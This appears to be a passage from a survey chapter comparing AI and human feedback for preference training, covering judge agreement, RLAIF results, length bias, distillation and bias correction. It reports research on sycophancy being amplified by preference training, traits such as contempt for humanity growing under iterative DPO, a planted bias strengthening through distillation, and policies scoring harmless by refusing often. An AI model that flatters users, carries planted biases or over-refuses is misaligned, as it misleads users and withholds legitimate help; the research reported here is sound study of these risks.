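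A fairer test holds out one person and compares both that person and the model with everyone else. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) reports this test for judgments of which argument is more persuasive. Pairs of people agreed only 56% of the time, while the model matched the majority 72% of the time. When one person was held out, the model agreed with the remaining annotators at least as often as that person did in 84% of comparisons. The model therefore still had an advantage under the fairer test, at least on a question where people find it very hard to agree.

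### Similar averages, different verdicts

Cui and colleagues also used the human verdicts to check GPT-4's evaluation of a chat model they had trained with UltraFeedback. On the 266 test pairs where at least two annotators agreed, the model's average win rate was 64.3% according to people and 67.3% according to GPT-4. The close match hides large differences in opposite directions. Against GPT-3.5-Turbo, the results on two of the test sets were:

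| Test set | Labeller | Win | Tie | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evol-Instruct | People | 68.1% | 17.6% | 14.3% |
| Evol-Instruct | GPT-4 | 57.1% | 8.8% | 34.1% |
| UltraChat | People | 46.3% | 19.5% | 34.1% |
| UltraChat | GPT-4 | 61.0% | 17.1% | 21.9% |

The percentages imply that the UltraChat comparison had 82 pairs, and that the trained model won 38 of them according to people and 50 according to GPT-4. The sample is small, but the trained model's lead was modest in the human judgments and wide in GPT-4's. Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that Cui and colleagues added as a second judge, differed even more from the human judges, giving the trained model 73.5% wins.

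On mathematics, logic and coding, GPT-4 judged more answers to be losses and fewer to be ties than people did. When an expert checked which answers were correct, the results closely matched the human verdicts. GPT-4 had apparently ranked some answers above others that were equally right or equally wrong.

### Human errors partly cancel, a model's repeat

Even if a model and a person have the same error rate, their labels are not interchangeable. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4 with paid crowdworkers on pairs of answers to everyday requests. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of three crowdworkers 65% of the time, and a fourth crowdworker agreed with that majority 66% of the time.

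The researchers then measured how often a label differed from the majority of three further labels from the same source. The rate was 35% for crowdworkers and 10% for GPT-4. Asking more crowdworkers therefore changes many verdicts and cancels some of the mistakes, while GPT-4 usually repeats its verdict, even when people disagree with it. Lambert's rule about noise and bias predicts this. Dubois and colleagues had to vary the model and prompt and flip a quarter of the labels at random before their AI annotators behaved like a human workforce.

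A formula in *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) extends the earlier one for noise and bias to labels whose errors are correlated. For the average of k labels from one source, the expected squared error is:

bias² + γV + (1 − γ)V/k

V is the variance of a single label around the source's average error, and γ is the correlation between the errors of two labels. The new middle term is the error the labels share. Like bias, it remains no matter how many labels a developer buys.

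Suppose human labels have no bias, a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.1, while AI labels have a squared bias of 0.1, a variance of 0.4 and a correlation of 0.8. With one label each, the AI error is 0.5 and the human error is 1.0. Averaging three human labels reduces their error to 0.40, which AI labels can't match because their error never drops below 0.42, however many are averaged. Preference datasets often have only one label per pair, but a reward model in effect averages over many similar pairs, so shared errors matter there too.

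Combining different models may remove only some repeated errors, because the models tend to err on the same questions. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven developers on questions about whether one sentence follows from another, each of which 100 people had answered. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. At that correlation, nine judges carry as much information as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. Ten human labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes across three such datasets.

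All nine judges were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 questions. If their errors were independent, fewer than one such question would be expected. In each of the three most strongly correlated pairs, the two judges came from different companies. The result was similar on a test of preference pairs, where the nine judges were equivalent to 2.0 independent votes.

Adding more AI judges doesn't recover the range of human opinion. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, compared the spread of 32 models' answers with the spread of people's answers on the same kind of question. Together, the models matched the human spread about as closely as two to four randomly chosen people would.

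### Newer models and expert annotators

Several models newer than PaLM 2 and the original GPT-4 agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 AI-generated research ideas on qualities such as novelty and importance. The experts' scores had an average correlation of 0.57 with each other and 0.59 with those of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Weaker models did worse, down to 0.43 for a small Qwen model, so model quality still affects agreement, as Lee and colleagues found with PaLM 2. Soundness was the only quality on which Astra agreed with the experts less than they agreed with each other.

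*The Alien Space of Science* (2026) reports a similar comparison for research reports. GPT-5.5 agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 58% of the time. The comparison used only ten pairs of reports, and the margin of error for the model's figure ran from 54% to 80%, so the difference could be due to chance.

Labellers agree more easily when they have a definite question to answer. In *PRBench* (2025), experts in law and finance checked whether answers met a list of specific criteria. The κ between two experts was 0.589, and the κ between GPT-4.1 and the experts was 0.605. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) reports a κ of 0.80 between humans, and half of the 54 models tested reached the human range, including gpt-oss-20b, a small open model.

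Good agreement on routine cases may not carry over to difficult ones. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* reports a median κ of 0.78 across ten studies, but it also reports that Claude Opus 4.6's κ with people when checking medical concepts fell from 0.78 to 0.24 after researchers altered the concepts. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), GPT-4o marked AI-written answers to a Polish legal examination. Although it had the marking criteria and the correct analysis, it missed many legal weaknesses that the examining committee found and barely distinguished good exam papers from bad ones.

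### Preferences that AI judges share with each other

When several AI judges agree, they may all have picked the better answer, or they may share a preference that people don't have. Mukherjee and colleagues separated these cases by measuring agreement among judges, among people, and between the two. In ratings of how natural an answer sounded in one of eight Indian languages, the correlation was 0.36 between two judges and 0.36 between two people, but only 0.21 between a judge and a person. The two groups were equally consistent but rated quality by different standards. Most of the gap closed when raters checked whether an answer met verifiable requirements.

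*NormasTCU* (2026) shows the same pattern for judgments of whether a document is relevant to a search in Brazilian Portuguese. Agreement (κ) ranged from 0.63 to 0.91 among AI labellers and from 0.55 to 0.73 among people, but only from 0.32 to 0.53 between the two groups. Some of the AI pairs were the same model with two prompts, which raises the top of the AI range.

In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) placed the same advertisement before, early in, late in or after a chatbot's reply and asked people which version they preferred. People liked it best late in the reply when it had no label, but after the reply when it was marked as sponsored. Seven of the eight AI judges shared a preference for placing it after the reply in both cases.

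The judges, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, matched individual human verdicts 44–50% of the time, where guessing among three options would give 33%. Ai and colleagues also trained a small Qwen model on human verdicts about some of the conversations and tested it on the others. It outscored every judge, reaching 56% on unlabelled advertisements. Noise in the human labels therefore can't fully explain the judges' low agreement, because people's preferences had a pattern that a model could learn and that the larger models had missed.

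An AI judge that disagrees with human preferences isn't always wrong. In *DSArena*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave three AI judges 500 pairs of data-analysis reports on which users had voted. Users chose the report with more figures 13% more often than the judges did, and the longer report 11% more often. The judges' explanations focused more on validation and on whether the statistics supported the conclusions. These disagreements are errors if the judges are meant to predict what users will choose, but not necessarily if they are meant to find the sounder analysis, because the charts may have swayed the users.

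### Whose preferences AI labels match

Average agreement can also hide differences between groups of people. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared 23 open models with annotators of known gender, age, race and education, who had rated texts for politeness, intimacy or offensiveness. The models matched White and college-educated annotators best. Models trained as assistants matched White annotators more closely than Black annotators, and the average gap was equivalent to moving nearly a fifth of the ratings by one step on a five-point scale.

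Occhipinti and colleagues tried to improve agreement by telling the model whose judgment to reproduce. This moved its ratings closer to those of majority groups but further from those of minority groups, and that second shift was largest for offensiveness. A developer who used such prompts to represent minority annotators could get labels that match those annotators' judgments less well than labels made without the prompts.

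Other studies disagree about which groups' labels models match least well. In *The Ghost Annotator* (2026), a study of content moderation, models matched the labels of men aged 18 to 30 from Sub-Saharan Africa least well on three of four datasets. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) reports only small gaps, which favoured majority groups in some datasets and minority groups in others. The choice of model, the prompt and the difficulty of the text all helped predict agreement. A developer can't safely assume that a gap found in one dataset, or the absence of one, will hold for the finished model's users.

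## Training on AI feedback compared with training on human feedback

Agreement studies do not show whether AI labels that differ from human ones produce a worse model. *Constitutional AI* did not show this either, because its reward model was trained on human and AI labels together. Lee and colleagues tested it directly by training two models that differed only in who labelled their preference pairs, then asking people which model answered better.

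### The same pairs with different labels

The policies were all versions of PaLM 2 XS, and the labeller was the much larger PaLM 2 L. The researchers reused the three tasks from their agreement study, with 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries and over 40,000 pairs each for helpful and harmless dialogue. For each task, they trained one reward model on the original human labels and another on PaLM 2 L's labels. They then used reinforcement learning to train an RLHF policy and an RLAIF policy from the same SFT model.

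Human raters ranked the policies' answers without ties. The table gives the win rates, along with estimates of what they would have been if both answers had been equally long:

| Comparison | Summaries | Summaries, equal length | Helpfulness | Helpfulness, equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF against SFT | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| RLHF against SFT | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| RLAIF against RLHF | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

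Before the length adjustment, none of the differences between RLAIF and RLHF was statistically significant, but a small advantage for either could have gone undetected. The study had about 2,000 rated items across all its comparisons, and a comparison with 500 items would have a margin of error of more than four points.

For harmlessness, raters marked each answer separately as harmless or harmful. The harmless rate was 88% for RLAIF, 76% for RLHF and 64% for SFT, and RLAIF's lead was significant. This measure does not account for usefulness, so a policy could score well by refusing often.

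Policies with equal win rates can also have different faults. When Lee and colleagues read the summaries, they found that the RLHF policy sometimes invented plausible details, such as the writer's age, while the RLAIF policy sometimes wrote run-on sentences. A blind rating of 70 examples showed no significant difference in quality.

The parity is surprising because the reward models trained on human labels predicted human choices better than those trained on AI labels. They matched 79.3% of held-out human preferences on summaries, compared with 74.2% for the models trained on AI labels, and 76.0% on helpfulness, compared with 67.8%. Liu and colleagues explain that such accuracy can be a poor guide to how well reinforcement learning will work, because it is measured on answers already in the dataset. Reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards new answers with unusually high rewards,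 where a reward model's errors may be very different.

The results cover only tasks where preference training worked. On another dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, neither RLHF nor RLAIF meaningfully improved on the SFT model after the researchers controlled for response length.

### How much of the gain came from length

The RLAIF summaries averaged 164 characters and the RLHF summaries 161, compared with 132 for the SFT model. To control for length, Lee and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicts the chance of winning from the ratio of the two summaries' lengths, then used its prediction for a ratio of one, meaning summaries of equal length.

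On summaries, adjusting for length cut RLAIF's win rate against the SFT model from 71% to 59%, and RLHF's from 73% to 61%. More than half of each policy's apparent margin above 50% was therefore associated with length. The two policies stayed about equal because training on human labels had lengthened the summaries almost as much as training on AI labels had. On helpfulness, the adjustment made little difference.

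The adjustment is crude because a longer summary may win by including an important fact, and the regression would then discount a real improvement.

### A labeller no larger than the policy

PaLM 2 L could have passed on knowledge that the small policy lacked. To test RLAIF without this advantage, the researchers repeated the summary experiment with PaLM 2 XS as the labeller. PaLM 2 XS was a poor labeller. It agreed with people far less often than PaLM 2 L did, and in 56% of pairs it chose the same position after the answers were swapped.

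People still preferred the resulting policy to the SFT model 68% of the time, or 59% at equal length. The drop from PaLM 2 L's 71% was not significant. One likely reason is that the researchers averaged each label over both orders of the pair, which cancels much of the position preference. The reward model then averages over thousands of pairs, which removes more of the noise. The reward model trained on these poor labels matched 66.4% of held-out human preferences, slightly more than the labels matched on a different set of pairs.

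Better labels may still help. Lee and colleagues used two different prompts to get labels from PaLM 2 L, then trained a policy on each set. One set agreed with people about two percentage points more often than the other, and raters preferred the policy trained on it 59% of the time, or 55% at equal length. One pair of policies isn't enough to establish how much a given gain in label accuracy improves a policy.

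### The labeller's score as the reward

A reward model learns from a fixed set of answers, so it can become out of date during training as the policy changes and its new answers look less like that set. *Direct RLAIF* avoids this problem by dropping the reward model. Instead, a general-purpose model rates each new answer from 1 to 10 during training, and the rating becomes the reward.

The reward uses the whole range of ratings that the labeller might give. The researchers take the probability P(i) of each rating i, rescale the ten probabilities to add up to one, and calculate the expected score:

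s = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10)

Suppose the labeller gives a summary a 7 with probability 0.2, an 8 with probability 0.5 and a 9 with probability 0.3. The expected score is 1.4 + 4.0 + 2.7 = 8.1. Rescaling scores from 1 to 10 onto a range of −1 to 1 gives a reward of about 0.58. If the labeller shifts 0.1 of the probability from 7 to 9 for a slightly better summary, the expected score rises to 8.3 and the reward to about 0.62, even though 8 is still the most likely rating.

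With PaLM 2 XS as the labeller, direct RLAIF, which uses the labeller's scores as the reward, beat the SFT model on summaries 74% of the time. It also beat a policy trained with a reward model based on the same labeller in 60% of comparisons, or 56% at equal length. Lee and colleagues suggest that direct scores stay up to date and preserve more of the labeller's judgment.

Another possible cause is that the labeller rates a single answer in direct RLAIF but chooses between two in ordinary RLAIF. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) reports that ratings of two answers disagreed with a ranking of them in 60% of comparisons, for both people and AI models. The same labeller could therefore reward different qualities under the two methods.

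In the helpfulness task, the labeller and the starting policy were exactly the same model. After training on its own ratings, the model beat the starting policy 66% of the time. The published length adjustment for direct RLAIF covers only summaries, so some of this gain may also come from longer answers.

### Imitating the stronger model instead

A developer with access to a strong model can have it compare the student model's answers or simply write answers for the student to copy. Lee's team did not test whether the student would have learned as well by imitating PaLM 2 L's answers as it did from PaLM 2 L's preferences.

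Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* that imitation often works as well as preference training or better. They point out that GPT-3.5 wrote popular example conversations, while the stronger GPT-4 supplied the preference labels. This was true of Zephyr's training data. Preference training may therefore look effective mainly because it makes up for weak example answers.

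To test this, the team took about 46,000 single-turn prompts from ShareGPT and trained several base models in three ways:

- SFT on GPT-3.5's answers to all the prompts;
- SFT on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts, then DPO with GPT-4's preferences on the rest;
- SFT on GPT-4's answers to all the prompts.

Using only a small share of the prompts for SFT did not hurt the DPO version much. In a preliminary test with Llama 7B, SFT on all the prompts worked little better than SFT on 10% of them.

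GPT-4 judged the finished models on AlpacaEval. Adding DPO on GPT-4's preferences after SFT on GPT-3.5's answers raised win rates substantially, by more than ten points in some cases, for every base model except Llama 7B. But SFT alone on GPT-4's answers matched or beat this for every base model. When GPT-4 supplied both the answers and the preferences, DPO added little or nothing. Results were similar with Claude in both roles. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the gains from AI feedback are "virtually entirely" due to the weaker teacher in the SFT stage.

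A simulation with only 100 possible answers illustrates a possible cause. The teacher's answers rank around the 80th percentile for quality and the student's around the 40th. One student learns from preferences over 500,000 pairs of its own answers, and another copies 500,000 of the teacher's answers. Preference training teaches the student to pick the best of its usual answers, but the student almost never writes an excellent one for the labeller to reward. Copying the teacher therefore gives a higher average reward. Preference training could give a higher reward than copying if the student sometimes wrote better answers than the teacher's.

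The benefit of feedback also depended on the base model. Mistral 7B reached a win rate of 71.1% after training on preferences over its own answers and 68.5% after training on preferences over Llama 7B's. Llama 7B reached 45.0% after training on preferences over its own answers, and using Mistral's better answers instead raised that only to 47.6%.

### Replies to the weak-teacher argument

The comparison had no human judges. GPT-4 used the same prompt to label the training pairs and to evaluate the models, which should have favoured the models trained on its preferences. That makes the win by the models trained to copy GPT-4's answers more impressive, but AI judges can also favour text that resembles their own. Human ratings would be needed to tell how much of the win reflects better answers.

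In Zephyr's ablation, DPO did better than training the model to imitate the top-scoring answers. Those answers came from several models, so the result is weak evidence about imitating GPT-4 alone.

Lee and colleagues' results are a better test because people judged them. A weak teacher could still explain the gains on summaries. The SFT model learned from the summaries in the Reddit dataset, and raters preferred the RLAIF policy's summaries to the dataset's 79% of the time. Training on a strong model's summaries might have improved the SFT model as much.

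The helpfulness result for direct RLAIF is harder to explain as imitation of a stronger model, because the starting policy itself was the labeller. A model can apparently recognise some of its better answers and learn to give them more often. This matters most to developers of the strongest models, who have no better model to use as a teacher.

Sharma and colleagues limit their claim to AI feedback in its usual form. They accept that training on human feedback improves on training on human-written examples, and suggest this is because people asked to write thousands of answers may not put much effort into each one. The same people may still prefer a detailed answer when they see it. A strong model can write a detailed answer every time. Having it compare two answers may even cost more than having it write one, because it has to read both.

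Newer methods partly remove the need to choose between imitation and feedback. *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook, describes *on-policy distillation*, in which the student writes an answer and the teacher scores every token, or word fragment. The score is the logarithm of the teacher's probability for the token minus the logarithm of the student's. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gave it 0.2, the score is log 3, or about 1.1, and training makes the token more likely. If the probabilities are 0.05 and 0.4, the score is about −2.1, and training makes the token less likely. The student thus gets detailed feedback on its own mistakes, many of which would never appear in the teacher's answers.

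### Sending hard cases to people

Developers can also combine human and AI labels, but this may not help. Lee and colleagues trained a reward model for summarization on both kinds. The resulting policy beat the SFT model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for a policy trained on human feedback alone, and the two policies tied when compared directly. The researchers suggest trying a much larger share of AI labels, or using RLAIF first and refining the result with RLHF.

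Another approach is to choose whether a person or a model labels each pair. According to Lambert, AI feedback looked like a complete replacement for human feedback in early work that tested models only on chat. Later studies with broader tests, including some reasoning tasks, got the best results by sending difficult pairs to people and the rest to a model. Miranda and colleagues call such mixed data *hybrid preferences*. At Lambert's prices, having people label 1,000 of 10,000 pairs and a model label the rest would cost about $1,090, compared with $10,000 for human labels alone.

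The difficulty is knowing which pairs to send to human annotators. Liu and colleagues give a formula for how much a simple reward model learns from a human label. The amount is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the predicted chance that people prefer the first answer, and it also grows with the difference between the answers' features. The product is 0.25 for a close call with p = 0.5 and 0.09 for a fairly clear case with p = 0.9, so other things being equal, the model learns almost three times as much from the close call.

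If human annotators review only the pairs the AI labeller is uncertain about, they will miss its confident mistakes, such as preferring an answer because it is longer. A developer can guard against this by also sending annotators a random sample of pairs.

Scarce labels can also be used to train a model that does the labelling. *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) proposes training a weak model on labelled data, then using its preferences instead of human ones on a large unlabelled set.

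### A small bias in a large dataset

Suppose people are indifferent to length, so the longer of two answers should win 50% of the time, but an AI labeller picks the longer one 60% of the time. With 100,000 AI labels, a developer would estimate that people prefer the longer answer 60% of the time, with a standard error of 0.15 points. With 500 human labels, the estimate would be about 50%, with a standard error of 2.2 points. The AI estimate is far more precise, but it is 10 points too high.

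In this example, the 100,000 AI labels have the same expected squared error as only 25 human labels, whose standard error of ten points equals the AI's bias. Pooling the labels barely helps, because the 500 human labels would move the combined estimate only from 60% to 59.95%. If the AI's bias were one point instead of ten, it would take 2,500 human labels to match the AI labels, which would then be a better choice than the 500 human ones.

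Training can magnify a bias like this. Under the usual model of preferences, a 60% chance of winning corresponds to a reward lead of log 1.5, or about 0.41. The best policy for that reward multiplies the odds of writing the longer answer by e^(0.41/β), which is about 58 with Zephyr's β of 0.1. A policy that initially wrote two otherwise equal answers equally often would then write the longer one 98% of the time. Real training pushes the policy toward this optimum but may stop well short of it.

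### Correcting AI labels with a few human ones

If people and the AI label the same small set of pairs, the difference between their verdicts estimates the AI's bias. In the length example, the AI would pick the longer answer in about 60% of the 500 pairs and people in about 50%. The developer would subtract this ten-point difference from the result for the large set, bringing it to about 50%.

The correction also has sampling error. If people and the AI agree on 80% of individual pairs, the standard error of the corrected estimate is about 2.0 points, only slightly better than the 2.2 points from human labels alone. If they agree on 70%, the standard error rises to 2.4 points, and the developer would have done better to ignore the AI labels.

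This problem shrinks when AI labels that track human ones poorly are given less weight. With the best weight and 80% agreement, the 500 human labels become as informative as about 800 would be on their own. *ABC-Align* (2026) cites two 2025 results on the limits of this technique. With a small trusted sample, the weighted estimate can still be worse than one from human labels alone. If an AI judge is no more accurate than the model it is judging, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of trusted labels needed by more than half, however many AI labels there are.

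Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply the same correction to DPO. They compute the loss on a large set of AI-labelled pairs and subtract an estimate of its bias:

corrected loss = AI loss on the large set − (AI loss on the trusted set − human loss on the trusted set)

The answers in the trusted set may come from different models, so the method gives more weight to pairs that resemble those in the large set. In its error bound, the term for human labels depends on the rate at which the AI disagrees with people, divided by the number of human labels. Halving that rate therefore halves the number of human labels needed for the same bound.

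To test the method, the researchers deliberately made AI labellers favour the first answer, the longer answer, or the answer that the labeller itself would more probably have written. These labellers agreed with the trusted labels only 63% to 67% of the time. In the main tests, 20% of the pairs had trusted labels. The win rates were:

| Task and added bias | Labels simply mixed | Corrected | All labels trusted |
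|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, first answer | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| Summaries, longer answer | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Dialogue, labeller's own style | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |

The correction closed between 29% and 55% of the gap between mixed and fully trusted labels. On summaries, correcting with 10% trusted labels gave a win rate of 73.4%, slightly higher than the 72.5% from mixing in 30% trusted labels without correction. The gain on dialogue was about the size of its margin of error, and the margins of error do not include variation between training runs.

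A second method from the same paper, which estimates preference probabilities directly, was less dependable. GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model that had no part in the training, judged its summaries no better than those of the uncorrected version. When the share of trusted labels rose to 30%, its summaries were clearly worse, with a win rate of 63.5% compared with 68.8% for the uncorrected version.

Models did all the labelling and judging in these experiments. A sentiment classifier supplied the trusted labels for film reviews, and Claude Haiku 5.5 supplied those for summaries and dialogue. The same models produced the win rates in the table. Xia and colleagues showed that a few labels from one model can partly correct many from another. Human labels are noisier and vary from person to person, so a developer would probably need more of them to get the same correction.

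## Style, errors and opinions that students copy from teachers

After its first round of supervised fine-tuning, Zephyr had two obvious faults copied from its training data, UltraChat. It often got capital letters wrong, as did about 5% of the data. It also opened answers to simple questions with phrases such as "I don't have personal experiences", including when Tunstall and colleagues asked how to clean a car. The team used a capitalisation fix and filters to address both faults.

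These faults were easy to fix because they were common and had a recognisable form. If a model makes an error in 5% of its replies, someone who reads 50 replies has a 92% chance of seeing it. If the error appears in one reply out of 2,000, the chance is 2.5%. Once a person has noticed a stock phrase, a program can search 1.5 million dialogues for it, but false dates and slanted summaries have no fixed wording to search for. Reading the data doesn't help with *subliminal learning*, in which a student acquires a trait from data that does not mention it.

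### Imitating ChatGPT's style

In early 2023, several groups reported that low-cost imitations of ChatGPT were nearly as good as the original. Vicuna's developers, for example, claimed 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, tested such claims by fine-tuning GPT-2 and LLaMA models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations collected from the web.

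About 70 crowdworkers compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model had written each answer. They rated roughly 70% of the students' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

Tests with fixed answers gave a very different result. On Natural Questions, which asks for facts found in Wikipedia, the 13B model scored 20 before imitation training and 15 after it, while ChatGPT scored 31. More imitation data did not improve the students' knowledge or coding, but a larger base model did. Part of the drop on Natural Questions may have occurred because the test counts only exact matches and the students had learned to give long answers.

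The students had come very close to ChatGPT in style. The last column of this table compares two ChatGPT answers to the same prompt, which is about the best an imitator could do:

| Measure | LLaMA before training | After 150 million tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
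| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 98% | 98% |

In one example, a student model's explanation of the difference between two reinforcement learning algorithms had an introduction, a list and a summary, like ChatGPT's, but was completely wrong. Crowdworkers without the relevant expertise could easily miss this, and GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends as theirs.

Gudibande and colleagues also warn that fine-tuning a model on facts it doesn't know may teach it to guess. That could help explain why Alpaca seemed to invent facts more often than its teacher. But students also copied some of ChatGPT's good behaviour and became less toxic as they learned to decline the same kinds of request.

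Narrow imitation worked much better. The 13B model scored 27 after training on 6,000 short questions and answers that ChatGPT had written in the style of Natural Questions. Some of this gain, too, may come from learning the format.

### Distilling reasoning

The paper's pessimistic conclusion about ability has not held up for reasoning. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released small Qwen and Llama models fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions from its reasoning model R1. These models beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on competition mathematics. A worked solution contains the steps as well as the result, so the student can learn a reusable procedure. Developers can also check the final answers and discard incorrect solutions. The base models were far better than the original LLaMA, which fits Gudibande and colleagues' finding that a student's ability depends heavily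 on its base model.

A student can reason better and still have other faults. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) reports that models distilled from a reasoning teacher produced stereotypes on 10.50% of harmless prompts, compared with 4.91% for ordinary chat models. The difference in toxicity was smaller (20.28% compared with 17.72%), and the distilled models leaked less private information. Because these figures compare the students with other chat models and not with their teachers, the extra stereotyping could come from the teacher or from the switch to long reasoning.

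### Why rankings can push a bias further than answers

Supervised fine-tuning trains the student to reproduce features of the teacher's answers at the same rates. If the teacher agrees with a user's mistaken claim 60% of the time, a student that imitates it perfectly will also agree 60% of the time.

If an AI judge prefers the answer that agrees with the user in 60% of pairs, a student trained on those rankings may score best by agreeing almost every time. The student can thus become more agreeable than its teacher, even if the teacher never wrote a flattering answer.

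If the judge's verdicts are evenly split, the DPO loss is lowest when the log-ratios of the two kinds of answer are equal, so the student keeps whatever leaning it started with. Supervised fine-tuning on evenly split answers would instead pull the student towards giving each kind half the time.

The evidence is strongest for length. Summaries grew longer when Lee and colleagues trained a model on AI preferences, but almost as much when they used human ones. In *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, Ren and colleagues (2024) argue that training a model repeatedly on its own output strengthens its existing biases, and they tested this with length in DPO.

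The evidence on confidence is less direct. GPT-4 rated the ChatGPT imitators highly although their confident answers were often wrong, and using such ratings as preferences would reward that tone. The argument that students copy *sycophancy* (flattering users or agreeing with them regardless of the facts) is based mostly on the mechanism and on experiments with other traits.

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave small open models a trait, such as superstitious optimism or contempt for humanity, then trained each new model on its predecessor's output. With supervised fine-tuning, traits usually held steady or faded. The rare exceptions were fragile. Optimism grew over the cycles when the first model had learned from 24 examples of it, but faded with 26. None of ten repeats with new random seeds reproduced the growth.

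DPO gave a different result when each round continued from the previous model. The researchers always marked the newest model's answers as better than the original model's, and traits grew reliably, sometimes to an extreme. The answers mostly stayed coherent, though sentences became very short in some runs. The growth almost entirely disappeared when each round restarted from the original model.

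Restarting each round of preference training from the original model keeps a trait from compounding across rounds. Suppose one round doubles the odds of a trait that starts at 50%. Five rounds that each build on the last would raise the odds to 32 to 1, or 97%, while any round that starts from the original model would raise them only to 2 to 1, or 67%.

Roe and colleagues call sycophancy a natural candidate for such growth because users may keep rewarding it. However, their DPO tests did not include sycophancy, and no AI judge ranked the answers. Instead, the newest model's answers were always marked as preferred, to simulate a judge that always favours the trait. This is probably harsher than real feedback.

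### Political opinions

A student model's political leaning can come from sources other than its teacher. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) used AI classifiers to estimate the political leaning of documents from the training data of three open models. For Olmo 3, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 1.77 to 1 in the main pre-training data, 6.28 to 1 in the supervised fine-tuning data and 4.46 to 1 in the DPO data.

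The models' political slant may not come mainly from fine-tuning, since less than 3% of the fine-tuning data had any political leaning and most of the base models already expressed the positions common in their training data. Ceron and colleagues did not separate text written by AI teachers from text written by people, so their ratios don't measure how much of the slant came from the teachers.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, measured the effect of a slant in fine-tuning data by varying it directly. They took 200 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans most often gave different answers. They trained three base models on 11 mixtures of these answers, with the Democratic share ranging from 0% to 100%, and did the same for groups that differed in education or religion. The opinions came from people, but an AI teacher with a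 slight leaning would produce data with the same kind of imbalance.

Every training method exaggerated the imbalance on the questions that the data covered. The exaggeration remained when the researchers compared the full probabilities, so it was not only the result of models always giving their most probable answer, which would turn a 60% probability into a 100% rate. Even supervised fine-tuning overshot its data, whereas simple imitation would have reproduced the same imbalance. On questions outside the training data, the models leaned the same way, but less strongly.

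The exaggeration was weakest when training ended with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, and it mostly disappeared when the models reasoned before answering. Even then, a model trained on mostly Democratic answers gave mostly Democratic answers.

Removing a political leaning was harder with DPO than with supervised fine-tuning, as expected from the DPO loss. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly even mixture brought all 11 differently slanted versions of Llama 3.1 8B to balance. DPO on an even mixture left them close to where they had started, and the most slanted versions needed a clear majority of opposing answers to reach balance. A developer who finds that a student has copied its teacher's political views therefore can't rely on neutral rankings to remove them.

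An encyclopedia written by a model can shift a student in the same way. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) compares models trained further on political text from Wikipedia with models trained further on matching text from Grokipedia, which xAI's Grok largely writes. In debates, the original Qwen3-8B was more willing to adopt the positions of left-leaning users. Training on Grokipedia reversed this pattern in Qwen3-8B and largely erased it in the larger Qwen3-32B. The study doesn't measure Grok's own leaning, so it can't show whether the students ended up closer to the political centre than Grok or further from it.

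The Wikipedia version is an important control because fine-tuning alone can change a model's political scores. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) reports significant shifts after at least half of the fine-tuning tasks tested, regardless of what the data was about. Researchers who only compare scores before and after training could therefore attribute a shift to the teacher when any data would have caused it.

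### Does the student end up more biased than its teacher?

A student model can become more biased than its teacher, particularly when the student is much smaller. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) examines distillation from teachers trained not to rely on *spurious correlations*, patterns that help with prediction in the training data but have nothing to do with the right answer. In many cases, the students relied on these patterns more than their teachers did. Distillation preserved the correction best when teacher and student were similar in size. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025), a bias deliberately planted in a teacher became stronger in the student.

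A model that trains on its own output can also become more biased. In *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) mixed real professional biographies with ones written by Llama 3.1 8B, then fine-tuned Llama on the mixture. The model became better at identifying men's professions and worse at identifying women's. It also recommended higher salaries for both groups, but the increase was larger for men.

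Counting the men and women in the data would not have predicted this result. With a neutral prompt, Llama wrote more biographies of women than of men in most of the professions studied. The bias may lie in how the biographies describe people rather than in the number about each gender.

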